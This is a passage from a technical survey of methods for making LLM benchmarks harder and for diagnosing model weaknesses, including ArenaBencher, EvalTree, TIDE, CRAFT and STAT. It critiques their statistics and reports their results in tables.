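
If one model's failures guide the rewriting, the new questions may exploit that model's quirks. Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ArenaBencher*, try to prevent this by averaging over several models. For each question in an existing benchmark, their method works as follows:

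1. A language model describes the ability that the question tests, such as multi-step arithmetic.
2. It writes several new versions that should test the same ability, each with an answer. A second model rejects versions with wrong answers or a different purpose.
3. A few models, chosen at random, try each version. If there are K models in total, the method uses the square root of K, rounded up, so nine models would give three. It favours models that it has used less often.
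4. The method calculates each model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, and averages it over the chosen models.
5. The versions with the highest average loss become examples for the next round of rewriting. After a fixed number of rounds, the hardest version replaces the original question.

Liu and colleagues applied this to school mathematics, common-sense questions and harmful requests, and reported that the new versions were harder and revealed new failure modes. But one model's loss can still dominate an average. If three models have losses of 9, 0 and 0 on one version and 2 each on another, the first version has the higher average loss, although only one model does badly on it.

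Using more models also does not protect against wrong answer keys, because a wrong key raises every model's loss. Suppose 3% of the versions have wrong keys that the checking model missed, and the method chooses the hardest of ten. About 26% of the time, at least one of the ten has a wrong key (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If the faulty version always looked hardest, about a quarter of the questions in the finished benchmark would have wrong keys.

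Liu and colleagues measure how well a benchmark separates models by the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. They call a benchmark fair when failures are spread evenly over the models, and define fairness as

1 − (average distance of the models' failure counts from their mean) / (number of questions)

When each answer is either right or wrong, a model's share of failures is 1 minus its accuracy, so fairness equals 1 minus separation and no change to the benchmark can raise both. For example, three models that score 40%, 60% and 80% have a separation of 13.3% and a fairness of 86.7%. This definition of fairness treats real differences in ability as unfairness. A more useful check would compare the models used to choose the questions with equally good models that were not.

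### Scientific and computer tasks that evolve

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for agents that analyse scientific data. One system plans what a task should test, prepares the data files and works out the answer. Agents then attempt the task several times, and a judge examines their work. If the task was too easy or had no clear answer, the system revises it. It also keeps notes on what made earlier tasks too easy and uses them to plan new ones.

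In a simple example, an agent must predict the crystal structure of a compound from the sizes of its ions. The files contain the sizes and the rules for classifying structures, but the agent has to work out which ratios to calculate.

On the new tasks, agents' average accuracy was 22.4 percentage points lower than on a human-made benchmark in computational biology, and 25.5 points lower in materials science. Part of this drop is expected, because the system keeps revising tasks until agents often fail them. The new tasks received higher average quality ratings than the human-made ones in both fields and in clinical imaging. This is some evidence that they aren't harder just because they are confusing, although a task can be rated highly even if its answer contains an error.

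Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, apply a similar idea to agents that operate desktop software. For the shared benchmark, they make tasks harder or add new software features based on how a whole group of agents performed. They write separate diagnostic tasks for one agent, making them harder after it succeeds and easier after it fails, to find where it starts to struggle. Scores on these tasks are therefore not meant for comparing agents.

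The table shows scores on the shared benchmark for four of the five agents. From the first round on, agents could earn partial credit.

| Agent | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 66.6 | 58.9 | 53.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.0 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78.0 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73.0 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 52.8 | 46.1 |

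The tasks became harder. Kimi-K2.6 fully completed 89% of the original tasks but only 19% of those in the fourth round. However, the benchmark did not become better at separating these agents. The range of their scores narrowed from 16 points to 9, and the two lowest-ranked agents swapped places.

Scoring the harder tasks is also difficult. The software that checks the results matched people's judgements 84% of the time. If its mistakes affect some agents more than others, they could easily explain the 1.5-point gap between Seed-2.1-Pro and Qwen-3.7-Plus in the fourth round.

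### What a harder benchmark measures

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, analyse what happens to a score when the mix of difficulty changes. They place each question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's chance of answering a question of difficulty z, its expected score on n questions is

(1/n) Σ s(zᵢ)

A benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the model. Two models that do equally well on easy questions but very differently on hard ones will get almost the same score on a benchmark of mostly easy questions.

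To compare a benchmark with the mix of difficulty that a developer cares about, Sun and colleagues calculate how far its questions would have to move along the scale, on average, to produce that mix. They call this distance W and prove that

|gap on the benchmark − gap on the desired mix| ≤ L × W

The gaps are between the same two models, and L is the fastest rate at which the difference between them changes with difficulty. If L is 0.5, moving a tenth of the way along the difficulty scale changes the difference by at most five percentage points. If W is 0.1, the gap on the benchmark can therefore differ from the true gap by at most five points, and the benchmark will rank the models correctly if the true gap is larger than that.

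Keeping only questions that current models fail can make W much larger. If a developer starts with questions spread evenly over the difficulty scale and keeps the hardest fifth, the average difficulty rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and W is 0.4. The benchmark can then misstate the overall gap by up to 20 points. It may still be the right choice for a developer who is interested only in very hard questions.

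Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in 25 popular benchmarks with a simple version of the statistical model behind computerised adaptive testing. For most benchmarks, they used the results of 12 models of very different strength. They compared each benchmark's questions with an even spread of difficulty, and W was at least 0.1 for ten of the 25. They recommend an even spread as a neutral default for developers who have no particular mix of difficulty in mind.

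They also prove that a benchmark can completely miss a change in ability in a range of difficulty where it has no questions. Running the test more often doesn't help. In the example, the easier four fifths of the scale have no questions, so a model could get much better or worse there without changing its score. For the same reason, Schröder's exam of failed programs missed a 37-point loss on programs that the model had previously answered correctly.

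Adding questions can narrow the gaps. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to a chosen difficulty. Adding three of these rewritten questions to each benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, contains 544 short tasks that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires a model to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and on closely related versions of a task. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images. A benchmark that keeps only questions every model fails would leave out most of these tasks, because the models usually get them right.

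Errors in the answer key also distort difficulty estimates. When the key is wrong, a good model matches it only by accident. The question then looks extremely hard, so developers should check the keys of the hardest-rated questions first. The difficulty scale is a single number that doesn't measure subject matter, so questions can cover every level of difficulty without including any trigonometry.

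## Turning benchmark results into a list of weaknesses: EvalTree and CRAFT

Developers can often use a model's existing results on thousands of benchmark questions to find out which skills it lacks, rather than just that it fails hard questions. EvalTree, which Zeng and colleagues used to find GPT-4o mini's weakness in trigonometry, groups the questions by skill and lists the groups where a model does badly. Unlike ProbeLLM, it doesn't need new test questions.

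The main difficulty is choosing the size of the groups. In a broad group such as algebra, good results on easier skills can hide a weakness, while a very narrow group may contain so few questions that the result depends on luck. EvalTree arranges the groups in a tree, with broad skills near the top and narrower ones below, so it doesn't have to settle on one size.

### Building the tree

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each question with its correct solution. It describes the skill the question requires in a short phrase, leaving out the details of the question.
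2. An embedding model converts each phrase into a vector.
3. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into clusters. EvalTree tries every number of clusters from two to ten and keeps the division that separates the phrases best. It then divides each cluster in the same way, and stops when no division separates the phrases well.
4. Working from the bottom up, GPT-4o mini summarises the descriptions of the smaller groups to describe the larger group that contains them.

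EvalTree measures how well a division separates the phrases by its silhouette score, the average over all phrases of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a phrase's average distance from the others in its cluster, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. EvalTree stops dividing a group when no division scores above zero.

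None of these steps uses the tested model's answers, so developers can build a tree once and use it for any number of models. However, failures from a recurring mistake, such as treating degrees as radians, would be spread over several branches, and perhaps no single group would look weak.

### Deciding which groups are weak

The user chooses an accuracy threshold, τ, such as 60%. A model that scores below 60% on a group may just have been unlucky, so EvalTree calculates how likely such a low score would be if the model's real accuracy were exactly τ. For n questions and r correct answers, the probability of r or fewer correct answers is

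Σₖ₌₀ʳ C(n, k) τᵏ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. This calculation is a binomial test. EvalTree considers the group significantly weak if the probability is below 5%.

Suppose the model gets 16 of a group's 40 questions right. If its real accuracy were 60%, it would get 24 right on average, and the probability of 16 or fewer would be about 0.8%, so the group is significantly weak. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025), which repeated the EvalTree analysis of MATH with five models, describes the rule as flagging a group when the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. In this example, the upper end is about 54%, below the 60% threshold.

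EvalTree then checks whether the weakness is limited to a narrower skill. It lists a group only if every direct subgroup with at least 20 questions is also significantly weak. If the 40 questions divide into two subgroups of 20, with 5 and 11 correct answers, the probabilities are 0.2% and 40%. EvalTree lists only the first subgroup, because the model may be fine at the second skill.

This check can also hide a weakness, depending partly on how the clustering algorithm divides the questions. If the model gets 8 of 20 right in each subgroup, the probability is 5.7% for both, just above the limit. EvalTree then lists neither the subgroups nor the parent group, although the model got only 16 of the 40 questions right. If the algorithm had divided the same 40 questions into four subgroups of ten, no subgroup would have been large enough for the check, and EvalTree would have listed the parent.

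Groups with as few as five questions can also appear on the list, but with a threshold of 60%, a group of five appears only if the model gets every question wrong.

### Some weaknesses will be false

A 5% limit is reasonable for a single test, but a tree built from several thousand questions can have hundreds of groups. Suppose there are 300 groups of 40 questions, and the model's true accuracy is exactly 60% on all of them. EvalTree counts a group as significantly weak if the model gets 18 or fewer questions right, which would happen 3.9% of the time. About 12 of the 300 groups would look weak by chance. The check on subgroups would keep some off the list, but small groups have no subgroups large enough to check.

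Statisticians often deal with this problem by using a stricter limit when they run more tests. Zeng and colleagues do not apply such a correction, so users must allow for the problem when they choose the threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 12 to fewer than one.

But a lower threshold also misses more real weaknesses. If the model's true accuracy on a group of 40 questions is 40%, the group has a 79% chance of being flagged as significantly weak with a threshold of 60%, but only a 32% chance with a threshold of 50%.

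Testing a model on new questions can show whether its listed weaknesses are real. Zeng and colleagues placed held-out questions in the tree by starting each one at the top and moving it to the closest cluster at every level. On four benchmarks, models generally scored below the threshold on the new questions in weak groups. Their scores also tended to fall as the researchers lowered the threshold, even when the tree came from MATH and the new questions came from CollegeMath, a different benchmark. If most of the listed weaknesses had been due to chance, scores on the new questions would have returned to the model's average.

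### Comparison with TextDiff and QualEval

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that produce a list instead of a tree. One of them, TextDiff, comes from *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to suggest how two collections of text differ and then checked the suggestions on a larger sample. Zeng and colleagues adapted this method by showing GPT-4o 50 questions that a model had failed and 50 that it had answered correctly, and asking for 20 possible weaknesses. They then kept the ones on which the model had the lowest accuracy.

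QualEval, a method from 2024, starts from the questions alone. A language model reads them in small batches, lists the skills they require, and merges the lists until 20 skills remain. The language model then rates how relevant each skill is to each question, and an optimisation program assigns every question to two skills. The skills on which the evaluated model has the lowest accuracy become the weakness profile.

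The first comparison measured accuracy on held-out questions that required the listed skills. On both MATH and WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, the models did worse on the weaknesses EvalTree listed than on those the other two methods listed. For example, TextDiff listed matrices and determinants as a weakness of Llama 3.1 8B, but the model got 60% of the held-out problems on that topic right, compared with 48.7% on the whole test set.

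GPT-4o mini decided which held-out questions required each skill. This gave TextDiff an advantage, because it had used the same procedure to choose its weaknesses. But the researchers compared the lowest accuracy that each method reached with any of its lists of at least a given length. EvalTree may have had more chances to get a low result, because it can produce many lists as the threshold changes, while the other two methods choose from 20 candidates.

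Nobody knows the full list of a real model's weaknesses, so this comparison could not show how many each method had missed. For the second comparison, Zeng and colleagues therefore invented a model with ten known weaknesses, such as geometric probability and prime factorisation. They set its chance of answering a question correctly to

p × dᵐ

where m is the number of these weaknesses that the question involves. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the imaginary model has a 70% chance on a question that involves none of them, 14% on a question that involves one, and 2.8% on a question that involves two. The researchers drew a right or wrong result for every question and gave the results to the three methods.

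The table shows how closely the questions covered by each method's ten weaknesses matched those covered by the planted weaknesses. Precision is the share of a listed weakness's questions that involved a planted weakness, averaged over the list. Recall is the share of a planted weakness's questions that the list covered, averaged over the planted weaknesses. F1 combines the two as in the question-answering experiments.

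| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

TextDiff and QualEval covered nearly all the planted weaknesses, but mostly by listing broad areas. One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree listed these formulas by name, while TextDiff listed polynomials and their roots in general. A developer who followed TextDiff's list would probably devote much of the training data to skills the model already had.

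All ten planted weaknesses were skills, so this comparison doesn't test whether EvalTree would find a recurring mistake that affects many skills.

EvalTree was also cheaper. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much in language model use, and QualEval about eight times as much. EvalTree needs one description per question and one per group, however long the final list is. TextDiff checks every question against every possible weakness, and QualEval writes a reason for each of its ratings.

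### Training data for the weaknesses

The third comparison tested whether the lists help improve a model. GPT-4o mini wrote new training problems, although developers can also use skill labels to give existing examples more weight. For each problem, it received one weakness from the list and five example questions from the profiling set, and it wrote the solution in a separate step. Each method produced only 128 problems for fine-tuning, and the researchers trained five times on each set with different random seeds.

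With a threshold of 40%, EvalTree listed nine weaknesses for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. Training on problems written to target these weaknesses raised the model's accuracy on the held-out questions from 48.7% to 52.4%. This gain of 3.7 percentage points was 2.5 times the gain from problems written with a generic prompt about mathematical reasoning. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming, EvalTree listed five weaknesses for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9% after the same kind of training.

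Training on problems written for the weaknesses EvalTree found also led to higher accuracy than training on the same number written for weaknesses found by TextDiff or QualEval. A specific prompt may produce better problems than a generic one even if the model isn't weak in that skill, but the other two methods also supplied specific prompts, so specificity cannot explain all of EvalTree's advantage. The EvalTree problems even led to slightly higher accuracy than questions taken directly from the profiling set, even though those questions match the test more closely.

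Accuracy on the whole test set rose, so gains in the listed skills were not cancelled out by losses in others. But the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the questions that revealed the weaknesses, and the difference between EvalTree and the generic prompt on MATH was only about 22 of 1,000 questions. When Zeng and colleagues instead built the tree with a clustering algorithm that always joins groups in pairs, accuracy stayed about the same on MATH, at 52.9%, but fell to 33.4% on DS-1000.

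### A second test with newer models

*TIDE* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested EvalTree on more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and used half to find weaknesses and half to check them. On the second half, accuracy on the groups EvalTree identified as weak was below the model's average in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

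The order of the weaknesses was less consistent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation between EvalTree's order and the order measured on new questions was 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.21 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that EvalTree's weaknesses fit the first half of the questions and do not carry over to the second half.

That conclusion is too strong. EvalTree lists weaknesses in the order it reaches them in the tree, not from worst to best, but Chen and colleagues treated this order as a ranking. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the model with the lowest correlation, accuracy on the weak groups was still 12 points below average on new questions.

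Their own method, TIDE, does improve on EvalTree in another way. EvalTree divides questions by the similarity of their descriptions, which may have nothing to do with how well models answer them. TIDE has a language model suggest ten ways of dividing a group, then uses the models' results to choose between them. One part of its score is the reduction in variance. When answers are either right or wrong, the variance within a group is

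accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a model gets half of 200 questions right, so the variance is 0.25. Splitting the questions into two groups of 100 with 90% and 10% accuracy reduces the variance within each group to 0.09, while splitting them into two groups with 50% accuracy each leaves it at 0.25. TIDE would choose the first split because it shows where the model is weak. With several models, the score also favours splits that make the differences between the models larger.

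Accuracy dropped more in TIDE's weak groups than in EvalTree's in 19 of the 20 combinations. Choosing divisions by their results increases the risk of fitting to chance differences, so TIDE accepts only groups with at least 100 questions. This means it can't detect very narrow weaknesses. It also needs many more calls to a language model.

### When the test is at fault

Zeng and colleagues also used EvalTree to find the problem with Chatbot Arena's votes on toxic requests. They ranked 64 models within each group of requests, using ratings calculated from people's votes, and looked for groups where strong models ranked unusually low. One was the group of toxic requests, where voters had placed GPT-4 below Alpaca 13B.

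To measure the problem, the researchers ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the requests and replies. It flagged 19.5% of the requests in this group as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the Arena. When the tool flagged only one of the two replies as toxic, voters preferred that reply 51% of the time across the Arena and 87% of the time in this group. In 97% of these comparisons in the group, voters either preferred the toxic reply or declared a tie.

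These last two percentages could come from as few as 38 comparisons, so they may be imprecise, but the difference from the rest of the Arena is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderation tool misses some toxic text, so the real share of toxic requests was probably higher.

The group's description gave little reason to doubt the weakness, since it referred to "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", which sounds like a skill a developer would want to improve. The useful clue was that much weaker models ranked higher. Even with such a clue, someone has to read the requests and replies before writing training data for the supposed weakness.

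### CRAFT: grouping the grading criteria

A long answer can be right in some respects and wrong in others. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may have chosen the wrong equation, made an arithmetic error or left out the units, and each mistake calls for different training. EvalTree counts any of these mistakes only as a failure on that question. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups grading criteria instead of questions to try to separate them.

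CRAFT, developed at Scale AI and published in July 2026, needs a benchmark with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A finance rubric might require the answer to identify the right line in a company's accounts before calculating a ratio. The researchers used 1,161 finance and legal questions with 20,443 criteria in total, or about 18 per question.

A language model describes the skill behind each criterion. CRAFT then groups the descriptions into a tree, so criteria from unrelated questions can be in the same group if they require the same skill. Another model judges whether the tested model's answers meet each criterion. The tree includes both the criteria that the answers meet and those they fail, so CRAFT can calculate a pass rate for every group.

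CRAFT chooses as weaknesses the groups of criteria with pass rates below a limit. It starts with a low limit and raises it until it has found enough groups, excluding any that overlap with one already chosen. Instead of using a statistical test, it requires each group to contain more than 30 criteria. This protects less against chance than the same number of independent results would, because one bad answer can fail many criteria at once. If a group's 31 criteria come from only three answers, its pass rate depends heavily on how those three happened to turn out.

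Gupta and colleagues compared training data written for the weaknesses CRAFT found with data written for those EvalTree found, and with data based on randomly chosen questions from the same field. Each method was limited to about 1,000 examples, with answers from the same teacher model. They fine-tuned four small models on the data and tested them on 13 other benchmarks, seven legal and six financial. The table shows the average scores.

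| Model and field | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, legal | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, legal | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

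CRAFT had the highest average in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the legal benchmarks, where EvalTree did slightly better. EvalTree did worse than random selection in three cases. Averaged over all eight, CRAFT scored 3.1 points higher than random selection and EvalTree scored 0.7 points higher. Most of CRAFT's lead over random selection came from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for the other two models it was never more than 1.4 points.

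These benchmarks are a harder test of general improvement than held-out questions from the same source. The questions that revealed the weaknesses required long written answers, while these benchmarks use formats such as multiple choice, classification and short numerical answers, so the models couldn't have done better just by learning the style of the original benchmark. However, Gupta and colleagues compare the trained models only with one another. Their results show which data worked best, but not whether any model improved on its original version, or by how much.

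The averages also hide some large losses. On the finance benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored higher with CRAFT than with random selection at classifying the sentiment of financial text (82.1 versus 71.8), but lower on questions that combine tables and text (36.5 versus 48.8) and on questions about company filings (12.7 versus 21.8). A developer who needed a model to read financial reports would have been better off with the randomly selected data.

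Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the scores varied when a trained model answered the questions several times, but that measure excludes variation between training runs. In a separate experiment with the same method, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.4 on the legal benchmarks instead of 53.0. Differences of a point or two between methods are therefore weak evidence, while CRAFT's leads of five points or more on finance are more convincing.

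It is also unclear how much of CRAFT's advantage comes from grouping criteria, because CRAFT and EvalTree build their trees differently and use different rules to choose weaknesses. The comparison with random selection doesn't isolate the effect of targeting weak areas either, because CRAFT's data also came from prompts that described specific skills. Writing the same amount of data for randomly chosen groups in CRAFT's tree would show whether targeting weak skills matters.

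To test the choice of group size, Gupta and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they chose the same number of weaknesses from a single level of the tree instead of letting the level vary. For Llama-3.1-8B on the legal benchmarks, the average score fell from 50.3 to 43.6 with the second-finest level and to 40.1 with the finest. Both are below the 46.9 that random selection reached in the main comparison, so training on weaknesses of the wrong size may be worse than not looking for weaknesses at all.

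## Fine-tuning on missing skills: STAT and Instella-MoE

EvalTree and CRAFT look for skills on which a model often fails. A model's written working can reveal more, because it may contain the exact step where an answer went wrong. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (STAT, 2025), He, Panigrahi and colleagues had a stronger model read a student model's working, name the skills the student lacked, and choose training data to match. They presented STAT at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

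STAT is designed for models that no longer learn much from familiar data. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and Qwen2.5-3B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, had both already trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. After fine-tuning on those problems again, Llama's score on MATH's test problems rose only from 44.0% to 44.8%, and Qwen's fell from 55.8% to 50.0%.

He et al. suggest two reasons. First, fine-tuning reduces the average error over all the examples, so once a model handles most of them well, its remaining weak spots hardly affect the average. Second, fine-tuning measures the error on each token given the preceding part of a correct solution, whereas in a test the model has to continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes.

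### Where the list of skills came from

STAT describes weaknesses using a fixed list of skills from *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024). To make the list, GPT-4 named the skill that each MATH training problem requires. Many of the roughly 5,000 names, such as "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation", were too specific to be useful for other problems. GPT-4 then merged the names into 117 broader skills, such as "understanding of triangles", and relabelled all the problems.

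To test the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 pick the skill each test problem needed, then gave it worked examples with that label before it answered. GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the problems this way and 50.3% when the examples matched only the broad topic, such as algebra, so the narrower labels carried some useful information.

He and colleagues reused this list, which they count as 128 skills divided among MATH's seven subjects. GPT-4o-mini labelled each problem with up to five skills.

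He, Panigrahi and colleagues had first used the labels to choose prompt examples, without any training. Their *AdaptMI* (2025) gave a small model skill-matched examples only for questions it found difficult, because such examples seemed to confuse it on easy ones. On algebra questions, replacing a fixed set of examples with skill-matched ones raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 44.8% to 55.1% on difficult questions but lowered it from 94.6% to 85.9% on easy ones.

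Some of both changes is regression to the mean, because questions were classed as difficult based on the model's answers with the fixed examples. In algebra, random examples gave 53.9% on the difficult questions and 92.1% on the easy ones. Most of the gain on difficult questions therefore came from replacing the fixed examples, while most of the loss on easy questions came from matching examples by skill. Matching helped more in geometry, where accuracy on difficult questions was 28.4% with matched examples and 23.2% with random ones.

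### How STAT chooses training data

STAT uses the same labels to build a training set:

1. The student solves 1,000 problems that the researchers set aside from the MATH test set. A reward model, trained to judge mathematical solutions, gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A problem counts as difficult if the final step or the average scores 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. This leaves about 500 problems.
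2. GPT-4o-mini reads the student's solution to each difficult problem and picks the skills the student failed to apply, usually two or three.
3. For each missing skill, one version of the method, STAT-Sel, draws several MATH training problems with that label. A skill missing from 50 solutions therefore gets ten times as many draws as a skill missing from five.
4. The other version, STAT-Syn, shows a language model three training problems with the label and has it write two new ones that use the skill, with three solutions each. It keeps a new problem only if at least two of the solutions reach the same answer.
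5. The student trains on 9,500 pairs of questions and answers, which cover about 4,000 different questions.

The method's first step doesn't need an answer key. Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.95, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.95. The third step's low score makes the problem count as difficult, even though the average is 0.86 and the final step scores 0.95, and even if the final answer is right. The filter deliberately includes such cases because a right answer can come from faulty working, but it also flags some sound solutions. In a check on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it caught 92% of the wrong answers, but 30% of the solutions it flagged had the right answer. For Llama-3.2-1B, it flagged more than 90% of the algebra and geometry problems, so it hardly narrowed the search.

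The paper describes the third step inconsistently. In the text, STAT-Sel draws five problems for each missing skill, but in the pseudocode it draws three. Five fits the other numbers better, because 500 difficult problems with an average of 2.5 missing skills each would give only 3,750 problems at three draws per skill, fewer than the 4,000 different ones in the training set. The paper also names GPT-4o-mini as the usual teacher but GPT-4o as the model used to write the new problems.

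STAT counts how often a skill is missing, without dividing by how often problems require it. A skill that the student lacks in 40 of the 400 problems that require it gets more data than one it lacks in 15 of 20, though EvalTree would rank the second as the greater weakness. STAT's approach is reasonable if the aim is to raise the total score, because the student fails more problems for lack of the first skill. But common skills tend to dominate the training data as a result. The skills most often missing were similar for all three students, and included solving equations and basic arithmetic. They were not simply the most common skills in the MATH training set, so frequency can't fully explain why they were missing most often.

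### An ellipse problem that fails on algebra

He and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about the ellipse kx² + y² = 1, where k is greater than 1. A circle passes through the ellipse's foci and touches the ellipse at its two points on the x-axis. The task is to find k.

The ellipse extends 1/√k from the centre along the x-axis and 1 along the y-axis. Its foci are on the y-axis, at a distance of √(1 − 1/k) from the centre. The circle has the same centre and passes through both the foci and the points on the x-axis, so the two distances must be equal:

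√(1 − 1/k) = 1/√k

Squaring both sides gives 1 − 1/k = 1/k, so k = 2.

The student reached an equivalent equation but wrongly simplified it to one that is true for every k, so it concluded that the problem had no single answer. The missing skill was solving equations, and STAT-Syn produced an equation to solve, with a square root in the denominator. When the researchers instead searched for similar problems and had a model write a new one from them, it wrote another ellipse problem, about the distance between the foci, which the student had already found correctly.

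In this example, the student swapped the lengths of the ellipse's two axes at the start of its solution, but He and colleagues mark this step as correct. The student still reached the right equation, but the swap is a geometry mistake, so some practice with ellipses might have helped too.

GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses are also uncertain in general. It is given the problem and the student's solution but not the correct answer, and it solves only 69% of MATH. When it checked its own labels, it judged 70% correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with only 43% of the missing skills GPT-4o-mini named. Some of the disagreement probably comes from overlapping names, such as "algebraic manipulation skills" and "algebraic expression skills". If the remaining errors are random, they would spread the training data over more skills than necessary, making the method weaker but not useless.

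### Results against other training data

He and colleagues compared STAT with five other training sets. One was the original MATH training set, with 7,500 pairs. The others had 9,500 pairs each, the same as STAT. Two used solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten, one for problems from the whole training set and the other for only its hardest problems. The last two started from the same difficult problems as STAT but used an embedding model to find the most similar training problems. One consisted of those similar problems, and the other of new problems that a model wrote from them.

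The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's results, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems. The "other tests" columns are averages calculated from the paper's scores on five test sets: GSM8K, the US competition AMC, a set of harder problems that combine skills from MATH, and two sets of altered MATH problems.

| Training data | MATH | Other tests | MATH after reinforcement learning | Other tests after reinforcement learning |
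|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 32.5 | 45.4 | 35.3 |
| MATH training set | 44.8 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 37.8 |
| Rewritten solutions | 45.2 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 38.4 |
| Hardest problems | 45.6 | 34.6 | 49.4 | 38.9 |
| Similar problems | 46.0 | 33.9 | 50.4 | 38.2 |
| New problems based on similar ones | 48.8 | 34.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| STAT-Sel | 51.5 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 41.7 |
| STAT-Syn | 50.2 | 36.6 | 51.0 | 40.3 |

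STAT-Sel raised the score on MATH by 7.5 points, while choosing similar problems raised it by 2.0. The 5.5-point difference is about 220 of the 4,000 test problems, too many to be explained by which problems happened to be in the test. The advantage was smaller when a model wrote new problems. Training on STAT-Syn's problems raised the score only 1.4 points more than training on new problems based on similar ones.

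The researchers also report scores on the test problems that the filter had flagged as difficult for the original student, which had solved 18.2% of them. Training on problems chosen by similarity search raised this to 26.5%, while STAT-Sel raised it to 26.6% and STAT-Syn to 31.7%. Since STAT-Sel and similarity search scored almost the same here, nearly all of STAT-Sel's advantage over similarity search on MATH came from problems that the filter had not flagged. Perhaps practice in basic algebra makes a student more reliable on problems it can usually solve.

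Ordinary training on the MATH training set raised the score on the difficult problems by 4.7 points but the overall score by only 0.8. The difficult problems made up at least half of the test, so the student must have got worse at the others. Schröder's model showed the same pattern after its first round of training.

The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-3B. Its MATH score rose from 55.8% to 58.4% with STAT-Sel and 59.4% with STAT-Syn, compared with 57.5% for the best of the other training sets. Its average on the five other tests rose from 42.0% to 45.4% with STAT-Sel and 45.2% with STAT-Syn, compared with 43.5% for the best alternative. Part of this gain came from fine-tuning of any kind. On AMC, for example, the original MATH training set raised its score from 26.4% to 33.6%, and STAT-Sel raised it to 35.5%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest student, rose from 26.0% to 34.5% on MATH with STAT-Syn,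 and no other training set took it above 28.4%.

Reinforcement learning reduced STAT's lead on MATH. For Llama-3.2-3B, STAT-Sel's lead over training on similar problems shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. Qwen2.5-3B reached 61.6% with reinforcement learning alone and 62.8% when STAT-Sel came first. The lead held up better on the other tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, STAT-Sel was 2.1 points ahead of the best alternative before reinforcement learning and 2.8 points ahead afterwards. STAT identifies a student model's weaknesses before reinforcement learning, whereas some later methods look for them during it.

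The table leaves out AIME, a harder US competition, because its scores are much less precise. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. He and colleagues gave each student 64 tries at every question and counted the question as solved if any try was right. A student with a 2% chance on each try would get credit for a question about 73% of the time (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). STAT-Syn raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 10 to 12 questions on the 2024 exam and from 5 to 9 on the 2025 exam. The paper's headline figure for this student is an average gain of 6.7 points over nine sets of scores, and the six additional AIME questions account for 2.2 of those points.

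### Adapting to a harder test

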